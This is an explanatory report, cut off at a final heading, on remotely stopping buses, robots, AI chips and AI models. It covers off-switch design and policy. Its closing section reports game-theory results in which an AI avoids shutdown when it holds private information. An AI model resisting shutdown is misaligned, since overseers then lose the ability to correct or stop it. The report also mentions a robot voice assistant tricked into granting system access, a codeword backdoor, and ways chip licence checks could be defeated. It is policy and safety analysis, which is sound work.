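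Under the regulation, an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, may make an upright humanoid fall, so its designer can't rely on a category 0 button alone. Emergency stops must also back up other safeguards, not replace them.

These general rules on stopping don't apply to the travel of mobile machines, which has its own rules. Besides following the stop-signal and heartbeat rules, a remote-controlled machine must stop at once if the driver loses control or if it detects a fault in a safety-related part. An autonomous machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, animals and obstacles, and some need both. Its control system must keep performing its safety functions while following a remote supervisor's orders. If the supervisor tells a robot to move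 to a safe place and somebody is in the way, the robot should still avoid them.

The regulation also covers the manufacturer's remote connection to the machine. Connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and control systems must withstand malicious interference that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not, which could be important in a dispute about why it stopped. But the five-year log of interventions and safety-software versions is only for showing national authorities that the machine complies, so a customer can't count on seeing it.

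All of these requirements concern hazards. A manufacturer that remotely brings a robot arm to a safe position and keeps it there hasn't obviously created a hazard, even if the factory is losing money. On a plain reading, the regulation makes remote stopping safer but does little to limit who may do it or why.

It also excludes cars, buses and farm tractors that come under the European Union's vehicle-approval laws, though it still covers machinery mounted on them. It therefore does not cover the Norwegian buses that made remote shutdown a public issue in 2025.

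### How a software link can stop a vehicle

A modern bus often carries a modem with its own SIM card, which connects the bus to the manufacturer's server. The bus sends fault codes and battery readings to the server, and the server can send new software to the bus. The modem passes that software to the small computers that control parts such as the battery and the motors.

An update can stop the bus because software controls whether the battery supplies the motors. A battery controller normally disconnects the battery if it detects a dangerous fault, and new software can change what counts as dangerous. An update can therefore stop a vehicle without an explicit stop command, even by accident. Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* describes a faulty update that left many hybrid Jeep Wranglers unusable.

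An update link is a worse way to stop a machine than an emergency stop. The designers of an emergency stop have chosen a safe state, tested how long the machine takes to reach it, and given someone on site a way to reset it. An update link has none of these safeguards unless the manufacturer adds them. If a bad update disables a bus, the driver may get no warning, and turning the key again won't help.

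Manufacturers have good reasons to keep remote access. It lets them fix a battery fault in thousands of vehicles overnight, without calling each one into a workshop. Removing it removes the risk of a remote shutdown, but operators must then find and fix such faults by hand.

### The buses in the mountain

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, tested two electric buses in 2025 to find out what such links could do. One was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. Nordiskbil, citing the newspaper *Aftenposten*, describes a secret test near Drammen that summer. The team put the buses inside a mountain, where the rock kept out other radio signals.

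Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* examines whether the buses could spy on people and whether the supplier could interfere with the vehicle. It reports that the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not transmit pictures. The Yutong bus could receive software over the air, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong also had access to its bus's control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable.

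The test is good evidence of remote access to one model of bus, but weaker evidence of a difference between Chinese and European manufacturers, because the Yutong was also three years newer and remote updates have become more common. Movia, a Danish operator with 262 Yutong buses, said the Norwegian advisers had told a conference that the problem affected all vehicles with such electronics.

There is no evidence that anyone has used the link to stop a bus in service. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that Danish authorities had not told Movia of any case. Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told Carscoops that such use was unlikely but still worth taking seriously. About 850 of Norway's 1,300 or so electric buses are Yutongs, so if they all have the same link, one bad update could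 affect most of the country's electric buses.

Ruter also said that nobody could drive the buses remotely. Movia went further and said the findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This probably doesn't contradict Ruter's warning, because taking control of a bus means steering, accelerating and braking it, whereas stopping it may only require access to its power supply.

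The claim that Yutong could stop a moving bus is unconfirmed. Jalopnik says that the drive system could be shut down in motion and credits the Associated Press for its account of the test, but the Associated Press report does not mention motion. Neither does Ruter, nor EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025), which passed Ruter's findings on to other European transport authorities. The claim may still be true, depending on whether the bus blocks software installation or battery disconnection above a certain speed, but none of these accounts reports a test of that.

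Yutong told the *Guardian* that it complied with local law, encrypted the buses' data, stored it in Germany, and used it only for maintaining and improving the vehicles. That answers the concern about spying but not whether the company could stop a bus. The head of Yutong sales at Pelican, Yutong's British dealer, said that the remote functions could adjust things like air conditioning but not acceleration, steering or braking, and that staff installed all updates by hand with the customer's written permission. He didn't mention the power supply, which was what worried Ruter, though British buses may well differ from the one Ruter tested.

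The bus was fairly easy to defend because its critical systems had only one connection to the outside world. Ruter said it was developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine an update before it reached the bus. A delay would also let an operator test each update on one parked bus before sending it to the rest of the fleet, which would guard against accidental faults as well as malicious updates. However, it would also hold up urgent repairs. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

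A cruder defence is to remove the SIM card. Bus-News reports that this disconnects the bus immediately, but accounts differ on whether Ruter did it. Carscoops says Ruter was removing the cards, while Jalopnik says Ruter considered this and decided against it because other necessary systems might suffer. Ruter's own list of measures includes the firewalls and the delay but not card removal, which may therefore have been a fallback. *Norway Disables SIM Modules in Chinese E‑Buses After Remote Access Test*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says removal disabled GPS, passenger information and communications. The source is weak, but the loss is plausible because a bus without a data connection can't report its position to waiting passengers.

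Ruter's experts also found security vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform that lists Yutong among its customers. The platform's provider fixed them after receiving the report. An intruder who found them first might have posed a threat even if Yutong itself could be trusted.

### Intruders in Unitree's robots

The Go1 robot dog, made by the Chinese company Unitree, provides clearer evidence that intruders can use a manufacturer's remote access. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on the robot without telling customers. The public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-2894. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, outsiders could locate the robots and watch live video from any that were online. If the owner had kept the default login details,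 they could also take full control, which would include stopping the robot or making it walk.

Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. They also found that Go1s at universities including MIT and Princeton could have been vulnerable at some point, though that doesn't mean anyone broke into them.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the flaw intentional. Makris, who had examined the robot, could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had just done sloppy work. Intent matters in deciding whether to trust Unitree, but it makes little difference to an owner whose robot strangers can access.

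Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's connection service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It said it had shut the service down and that its newer models were not affected. By the company's own account, a single key gave its holder power over other people's robots. Unitree also said such services were common in robots on the market, so other robots may carry the same risk.

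Newer models have had problems too. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid and examined its software. He found persistent connections that sent sound, images and information about the robot's movements to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. The robot's encryption was elaborate but relied on fixed keys, so he could decrypt its configuration files. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot security company, so he has some interest in finding flaws, but he documented the connections on a real robot.

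His main findings concern spying, and a robot that sends data out doesn't necessarily accept stop commands. But Unitree advertises continuous over-the-air software updates for the G1, so there is also a way to send software to the robot. He also quotes an earlier review of the field, which found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

In December 2025, three researchers from the security company Darknavy showed at a conference in Hamburg that they could take over other people's Unitree G1 robots by radio, without ever touching the robots or knowing their pairing passwords. heise online's *39C3* reports that Unitree said only the next generation of hardware could fix the flaw. Robots already sold will therefore stay vulnerable. The researchers put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000.

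The radio flaw is in the owner's remote control, so unlike the Go1 flaw it is little evidence of Unitree's own access. It violates the older requirement that a machine respond only to its intended remote. The Darknavy team also tricked the robot's voice assistant into giving them full access to its operating system, and in a separate demonstration reprogrammed a G1 to punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword. The risk of a stranger setting a humanoid in motion is probably more serious than the risk of one shutting it down.

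### The disabled cars in Texas

In 2010, an intruder used a company's remote link to disable vehicles in Austin, Texas. Kevin Poulsen reported the case that March in *Wired*, in an article titled *Hacker Disables More Than 100 Cars Remotely*. A dealership, Texas Auto Center, fitted the cars it sold with a small box that could block the ignition or sound the horn, to press customers who fell behind on their payments. Staff sent the commands through a website, and a pager network carried them to the cars.

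In late February, customers began to complain that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop honking. Some missed work, and others called tow trucks or disconnected their batteries. The box could not stop a car that was already running, which limited the danger to people on the road.

Police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently laid off. The dealership had closed his account, but police said he got in through a colleague's. They alleged that he first looked up particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 cars with the device and began working through it alphabetically. He didn't need to defeat any security on the cars themselves, because he sent the commands through the system that normally controlled the devices. The trouble ended after five days, when the dealership reset the passwords on all its employees' accounts.

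## Off-switches built into AI chips

An intruder could disable the Texas cars because each one had a receiver tuned to a pager network. A smuggled AI chip, a processor used to train and run AI models, may be in a shielded building with no internet connection, where no stop command can reach it. Engineers therefore design off-switches for AI chips as dead-man switches. Each chip needs a chip licence, which is a signed permission that expires, and it stops or slows down without a valid one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) probably contains the most detailed published design.

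### From a random number to a working chip

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random number 128 binary digits long.
2. The chip sends the number out, probably through its owner, to an authority that decides who may use the chip.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number with a private key, a secret that it keeps away from the chip.
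4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it allows, and when the allowance reaches zero it stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, as the changing number does in the Boston Dynamics robot's check-ins. After 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number would match an old one is about one in 10²⁵. The signature also proves who answered, which the robot's check-ins did not. The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so someone who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy.

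Each block also does a small job the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to its address. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without disrupting those jobs. Laboratories can edit circuits with an ion beam, but the parts on the most advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve, and the attacker would need thousands of edits per chip.

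Petrie estimates that each block needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. However, any of these blocks could fail. If one faulty block is enough to spoil a computation, keeping such failures below 1% of chips would require each block to have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Petrie expects ordinary chip-testing methods to handle this, since modern chips already contain many third-party circuits that have to work.

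So far this is a design on paper. Petrie counts the gates and relies on earlier work for the compact signature-checking and random-number circuits, but reports neither a simulation of the whole block nor a working chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers added defences such as detectors for voltage glitches, which attackers use to make a circuit skip a check. Even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would add only about 1.5% to the chip's total, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

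A chip could also slow down when its licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months. The slowdown would rule out training a large model but might let the owner save data and move urgent work elsewhere.

### How long a licence should last

A licence can limit the amount of work a chip does or the time it may run. If it allows *W* operations, and the chip does *r* operations a second while busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the licence lasts

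T = W / (r × u).

A licence for 10²¹ operations lasts a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, on a chip running at its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half use it lasts about 23 days.

A busy chip that has just received this licence can keep working for 11.6 days without a new one. That gives the authority time to repair its computers if they fail, but it also delays a deliberate shutdown by 11.6 days, because the authority shuts a chip down by withholding the next licence. Doubling the licence would let the chip keep working through an outage of 23 days, but would also delay a shutdown by up to 23 days.

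Frequent renewal helps only a little. If the authority tops the chip up daily to the full 11.6 days, the chip always has at least 10.6 days left and can survive any outage shorter than that, but a shutdown can still take up to 11.6 days. Under any renewal schedule, the longest shutdown delay is at least as long as the longest outage the chip is sure to survive.

Ten thousand chips with this licence could together do 10²⁵ operations before stopping. According to Ansari, that is the training threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. A thief who seized a data centre of that size just after the licence was renewed might therefore be able to finish a large training run.

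The thief would have to keep the power on, because in Petrie's design the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip powers up. This prevents anyone from storing licensed chips for later use, but it also weakens the protection against outages. If a storm cuts the power and the network, the chips need new licences as soon as the power returns, even if they had ten days left before the outage.

Mark Nitzberg's minute-by-minute keep-alive signal is at the other extreme. He told Hall that an AI kill switch was still "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

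| | Time-limited licence | Operation-limited licence | Message every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it ends | On a set date | After a set amount of work | When a message fails to arrive |
| If the chip is idle | Permission still runs out | Permission lasts while the power stays on | Permission still runs out |
| What the owner must be unable to change | The chip's clock | The chip's counter | The chip's clock |
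| Longest outage or shutdown delay | The licence period | 11.6 days in the example, longer if the chip is less busy | About a minute |

If chips needed a message from the authority every minute to keep running, withholding the messages would stop them fast enough to interrupt an AI system that was doing damage. But a two-minute fault at the authority would also stop every chip that depended on it, including those working for hospitals or banks. As with robots, the designer could let chips miss several messages before stopping, which would in effect lengthen the licence.

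The number of messages is also a problem. Petrie estimates that for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day, the authority would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. One licence per block per minute would require almost 17 million a second. A practical keep-alive signal would probably go to a whole chip or data centre, which would be easier to run but would leave an attacker fewer circuits to defeat.

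Combining long licences with an ordinary stop command might be better. Connected chips would stop within seconds of a valid command, and would keep running during an outage at the authority. An owner could block the command, so the authority would still have to wait for the licences on stolen or hidden chips to run out.

### Stolen keys, lost keys and cut networks

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can sign unlimited licences. The thief can't use it to stop anyone's chips, because a forged licence only keeps a chip running. But the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it on existing chips, and anyone with the stolen private key can run those chips for as long as they last. Petrie therefore recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft unlocks only one batch.

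If every copy of the private key is destroyed, the chips will stop working permanently once they use up their allowances. Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security, and special hardware that stores keys and signs with them. Backups make theft somewhat easier, though, because each one is another copy to guard.

Requiring several signers can reduce both risks, depending on how many must sign. Suppose there are five keys, and each independently has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year. If all five must sign, the chance that a thief gets them all is about one in 10 billion, but there is almost a 5% chance of losing a key and with it every chip. If any three are enough, the chance of a successful theft and the chance of a permanent loss are each about one in 100,000.

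In practice, the signers' keys are not fully independent. If all five signers use the same model of secure hardware, one flaw could expose every key. Under a three-of-five rule, any three signers can also stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the choice of signers is political as well as technical.

An attacker who can't get the keys may still be able to block the licences. In case the network is cut, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically delivered storage devices as a fallback. A courier could reach a data centre before an 11-day licence ran out, but couldn't deliver a message every minute. Some data centres have no outside connection, for security. Their operators might object even to the roughly 10 kilobytes a chip must send out with each request, since stolen data could leave the same way.

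Mathematicians or a quantum computer could also break the signature scheme. To guard against this, Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, each block and the authority share a list of 10,000 secret binary digits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know about half the list and would typically have to guess 25 of the 50 digits requested. If the block allows one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

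### What was available in 2026

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods of controlling AI computing and rated how close each was to being usable. Some methods received different ratings for different versions.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies suspending customers, export controls, inspections of data centres |
| Near-term | Software that checks a chip's location, proof of a chip's software using existing security features |
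| Requires research and development | Off-switches in chips, remote disablement, counting operations on the chip |
| Speculative | Several parties jointly approving a training run by cryptographic means |

"Requires research and development" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work had started at the beginning of 2026, the new chips would become widespread in mid-2031 at the earliest. Chips without the switch would still be in use then, and China might be making competitive chips of its own.

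An off-switch could be added more quickly through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The H100 already checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and Petrie had earlier proposed adding licences to that system. This approach is weaker because an attacker who has the chip needs to attack fewer places. Nvidia built these security features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they don't protect the chip from an attacker with a laboratory.

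Ansari thinks perfect resistance to tampering is unnecessary. A government could alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would cost too much, so inspectors would mainly need to detect the attempt. Ansari worries more about a flaw secretly added during design or manufacture, because it would affect the whole production run. To detect such flaws, Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design.

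Ansari lowers the rating for remote disablement to "speculative" after considering politics. Whoever can switch off other countries' chips has power over those countries, and the companies that design and make advanced chips are concentrated in a few places, above all the United States. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and can't shut down a reactor from its headquarters. Splitting the keys among several countries would help only if importing countries trusted enough of the key holders, and nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

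### Nvidia's objection and China's questions

This suspicion affected Nvidia's business in China before anyone had built the kind of switch Petrie describes. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Its announcement included no technical evidence that the H20 had such a switch, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control.

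A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should have none, because a control built permanently into the hardware would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished such a control from the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone, which the owner controls. He also cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption project of the 1990s that gave officials access to encrypted communications and turned out to have security flaws.

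The argument about hackers applies most clearly to a stop command, since anyone who could forge one could switch off chips around the world. It applies less to a licence, because forging one only keeps chips running. An attacker could still cause a shutdown, though, by blocking licences or destroying keys. The comparison with phones is harder to answer, because in most proposals a government or another outside authority holds the switch, and the chip's owner has no say in whether it renews the licence.

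Nvidia can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden switch. Petrie acknowledges that outsiders would have to investigate the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys in detail before they could trust even an openly declared off-switch. A foreign buyer would need similar access to rule out a secret one. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose controls that might put customers off, although that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

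### The US Chip Security Act

The tracking that worried China's regulator was the subject of the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips. Its main requirement is to check where the chips are, which doesn't in itself give anyone the power to shut them down.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, since nothing moves faster than light, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years.

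Besides its provisions on location, the original Chip Security Act would have had the Department of Commerce assess whether to add further controls, which could include slowing chips down or a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a bill-tracking page on wtfvote.us.

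In June the bill's sponsor proposed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips have a way to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The methods it lists include on-site audits, regular declarations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks using a trusted server. It covers only chips for AI data centres, exempts those in the United States, and doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks. If a check fails, Commerce may require the company to report it.

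Audits may be the weakest of these methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. These need not be surprise visits, Rehman notes, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the June amendment uses the same wording.

The amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area, which could turn a location check into an off-switch. On a plain reading, this wording doesn't oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one. The amendment also tells Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" and lets it require improved mechanisms later. A future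 administration might argue that an off-switch is one of them, though a chip company could reply that Congress had specifically said it wasn't asking for kill switches.

The industry disagrees about whether even location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which does not cover shutdown. Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

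In July, China objected to the plan to put three chip measures into the defence bill, calling US chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. They mention no requirement for an off-switch. A former White House official told them the bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, but those are legal permissions for companies,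 not signed messages that a chip checks before it runs.

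## Shutting down the AI model that controls a machine

Withholding a chip licence stops everything the chip is running, whereas shutting down a single AI model leaves the chip working. If that model was steering a robot, the robot's battery, motors and smaller onboard computers still work, and what the robot does next depends partly on where the model was running.

### From the model to the motors

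A large AI model rarely drives a robot's motors directly. It receives camera images and a task, and returns a goal or a short series of movements. A simpler program on the robot, called the controller, turns these into motor commands many times a second. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to eight robot set-ups, including a humanoid. The model is too slow to keep a humanoid balanced, so a fast local controller moved the legs.

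The software that controls a machine can be spread across several owners' computers. In *ATLAS* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid learned tasks from videos of people, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the agent that directed the work. A separate PC handled vision and further training, and the program that tracked whole-body movements ran on the robot. Anthropic could have cut off Claude, or the laboratory could have unplugged the PC, but the robot would still have had the program that moves its body.

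The developer's power over a machine shrinks as the model moves closer to the motors:

| Where the model runs | What its developer can do | What keeps running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | Stop answering, revoke one customer's access, slow the service | The controller, perhaps still following its last instruction |
| The customer's own systems | Withhold updates and support, end the contract | The model and the machine |
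| The machine itself | Withhold updates | The model and the machine, even without a network |

### A model on the developer's servers

AI developers can cut off a customer by refusing requests from that customer's account. OpenAI did this to an engineer who had built a motorised rifle that aimed and fired on spoken orders, which one of OpenAI's models interpreted. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reports that OpenAI blocked the engineer for breaching its terms of service. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes the video that made the device famous. Losing access didn't disable the rifle or its motors, so the engineer could in principle have connected another company's model.

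Refusing a request also doesn't send a moving robot a command to brake. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) describes a design in which a model in the cloud picks a destination, and the robot's own controller plans the route and avoids obstacles. If the developer cuts off the model when such a robot is halfway there, the robot may well finish the trip before anything seems wrong.

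Slowing the service could be more dangerous than stopping it. The GPT-6 Astra research found that the model's observations could go out of date while it was working out what to do. If the delivery robot moves at 2 metres per second and an answer takes one second, the robot will be 2 metres past where it took the picture when the answer arrives. If the developer throttles the service and the answer takes five seconds, the robot will be 10 metres past. A simple timeout detects when answers stop but may miss late ones, so the controller should check the age of the picture behind each instruction and reject instructions based on old pictures.

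Some robots do almost nothing without the developer's servers. When Embodied ran out of money, it told owners that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would stop working when the cloud service ended. According to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*, nobody could replicate that service locally, and the terms of service let the company end it at any time without notice.

The first of those statements proved too pessimistic. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered owners software they could host at home in place of the company's servers. They had to install a final update on the robot and set up the software without customer support. A company that can switch off a service may therefore also be able to hand it over, if it still has staff to do the work.

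### A model in the customer's systems or on the machine

Factory networks can fail, which gives factories a practical reason to keep models on their own computers. NVIDIA's *Can AI Models Run Inside Factory Robots Without Constant Connectivity?* (2026) recommends running the model on the robot or a nearby computer for this reason, though NVIDIA has an interest in selling the hardware.

Once a model is installed on a customer's systems, its developer may have no connection to it. Anthropic says this is the case for Claude in classified government systems. The customer can still stop the model, and so can a cloud company if the customer rents its computers.

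The developer could add a licence check to the software, so that the model stops unless the customer renews. This resembles a chip licence but is much weaker, because a customer with full control of a computer can edit the program that does the checking. Petrie's design instead spreads thousands of checks through the circuits of a chip.

A model stored on the robot is even harder for its developer to reach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a model for robots that have to work without an internet connection. The company offers it only to trusted testers, so it controls who receives the model but not necessarily what happens to it afterwards. The robot's manufacturer may have more control if it can send new software over an update link like the ones on Unitree's robots.

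Robots have limited room for computers, which restricts the models they can run onboard. Microsoft Research reports in *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (2026) that moving the AI off the robot can improve its success at tasks. Some designs use both approaches. In *VLA Handover* (2026), a small model on the robot hands over to a larger one on a server when the small model seems likely to fail. On three sets of test tasks, this recovered most of the larger model's advantage with a quarter to a half of the requests. It did less well on a set of long tasks, where the small model rarely succeeded. Cutting off the server would leave such a robot able to do some short jobs but few long ones.

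### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads them has a complete copy. The developer can take down the original page, stop issuing updates or sue someone who breaks the licence, but this doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, which can still run without the developer's permission.

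People also modify their copies of a model. Physical Intelligence released a robot model called π0.5, and in December 2026 another company, Multiverse Computing, described two versions that were about 60% smaller. These ran on an onboard computer where the original ran out of memory, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026). If Physical Intelligence found a dangerous fault in π0.5, it could warn Multiverse and publish a corrected version, but it couldn't replace the smaller models on other people's robots. A search for exact copies of the original file would also miss the smaller models.

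Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. He called a global one "almost impossible". Cryptography and cybersecurity tools can help isolate a system, but only if defenders know where it is running.

That condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the number of copies grows. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy of a model, independently of the others. With 100 copies, they have about a 37% chance of finding them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about one in 23,000. A duty to keep the ability to shut a model down, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would therefore be very hard to meet for published weights.

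This matters less for a single dangerous robot than for a dangerous model. A robot is in one place and runs on a battery, so people nearby can often stop it without knowing anything about the model. But they can't stop the same model from running on other robots.

### The controller that takes over

Shutting down the model that controls a humanoid robot can leave the robot halfway through lifting a box. A program on the robot has to keep it balanced and bring it to a safe state without depending on the model or the network.

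Robot designers often include a simpler controller that can take over from the main one. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a capable controller that runs the machine within known limits and a more conservative one that takes over outside them, with safety properties that engineers understand well. The article notes that systems built on large AI models typically lack verified fallbacks and precise conditions for switching to them.

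*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes one way to keep a robot's safety checks running when a larger AI model is cut off. Software on the robot proposes several movements, and the larger model, which may run on a nearby server, predicts their results and ranks them. The robot uses the latest ranking without waiting for a new one. If that ranking is too old or the link fails, the robot continues without it but performs worse. An onboard program called a shield still blocks movements that break the safety limits, and the robot also has further fallbacks and a safe-stop controller on board.

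A simple controller has no information about the task the model was carrying out. Suppose a humanoid is carrying a pan of hot oil when its model stops. A balance controller might sit the robot down perfectly but spill the oil on somebody's feet. The model could send a fallback with each instruction, such as putting the pan on the nearest counter, much as a drone's pilot chooses a lost-link response before take-off. The controller would still need to check that the counter was clear.

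### The off-switch game

A fallback controller makes a shutdown safer, but the model may still have a reason to prevent one. A machine built only to finish a task has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish the task after somebody switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would do better to leave its off-switch alone.

In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how good a given action would be. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

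If the robot chooses alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over the possibilities. If it waits, and the person knows U and chooses well, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the robot can get alone:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0.

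For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the robot were certain that U was +10, it would gain nothing by waiting. Its incentive to keep the switch comes from its uncertainty and the person's better information.

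Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person's informed decision with a random event such as lightning. If we extend the example beyond their paper so that the person switches the robot off with probability *q* for reasons unrelated to U, waiting is worth 6(1 − *q*), which is at least 2 only if *q* is at most 2/3.

A more confident robot would tolerate far fewer unrelated shutdowns. If *U* were +10 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise, acting alone would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5(1 − *q*), so waiting would be better only while *q* was below about 5%. A dead-man switch that trips whenever a lorry blocks the signal could easily exceed that, as could a lender that stops machines over missed payments. In this theory, each unrelated shutdown weakens the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, much as uncomfortable pedals gave train drivers a reason to wedge them down.

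People also make mistakes. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but the paper finds that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies.

The basic game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI is trying to help. Allowing limited communication between them can make the AI defer even less. The original result therefore describes incentives under particular conditions and doesn't guarantee that any real model will accept a shutdown.

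### Keeping the stop outside the model

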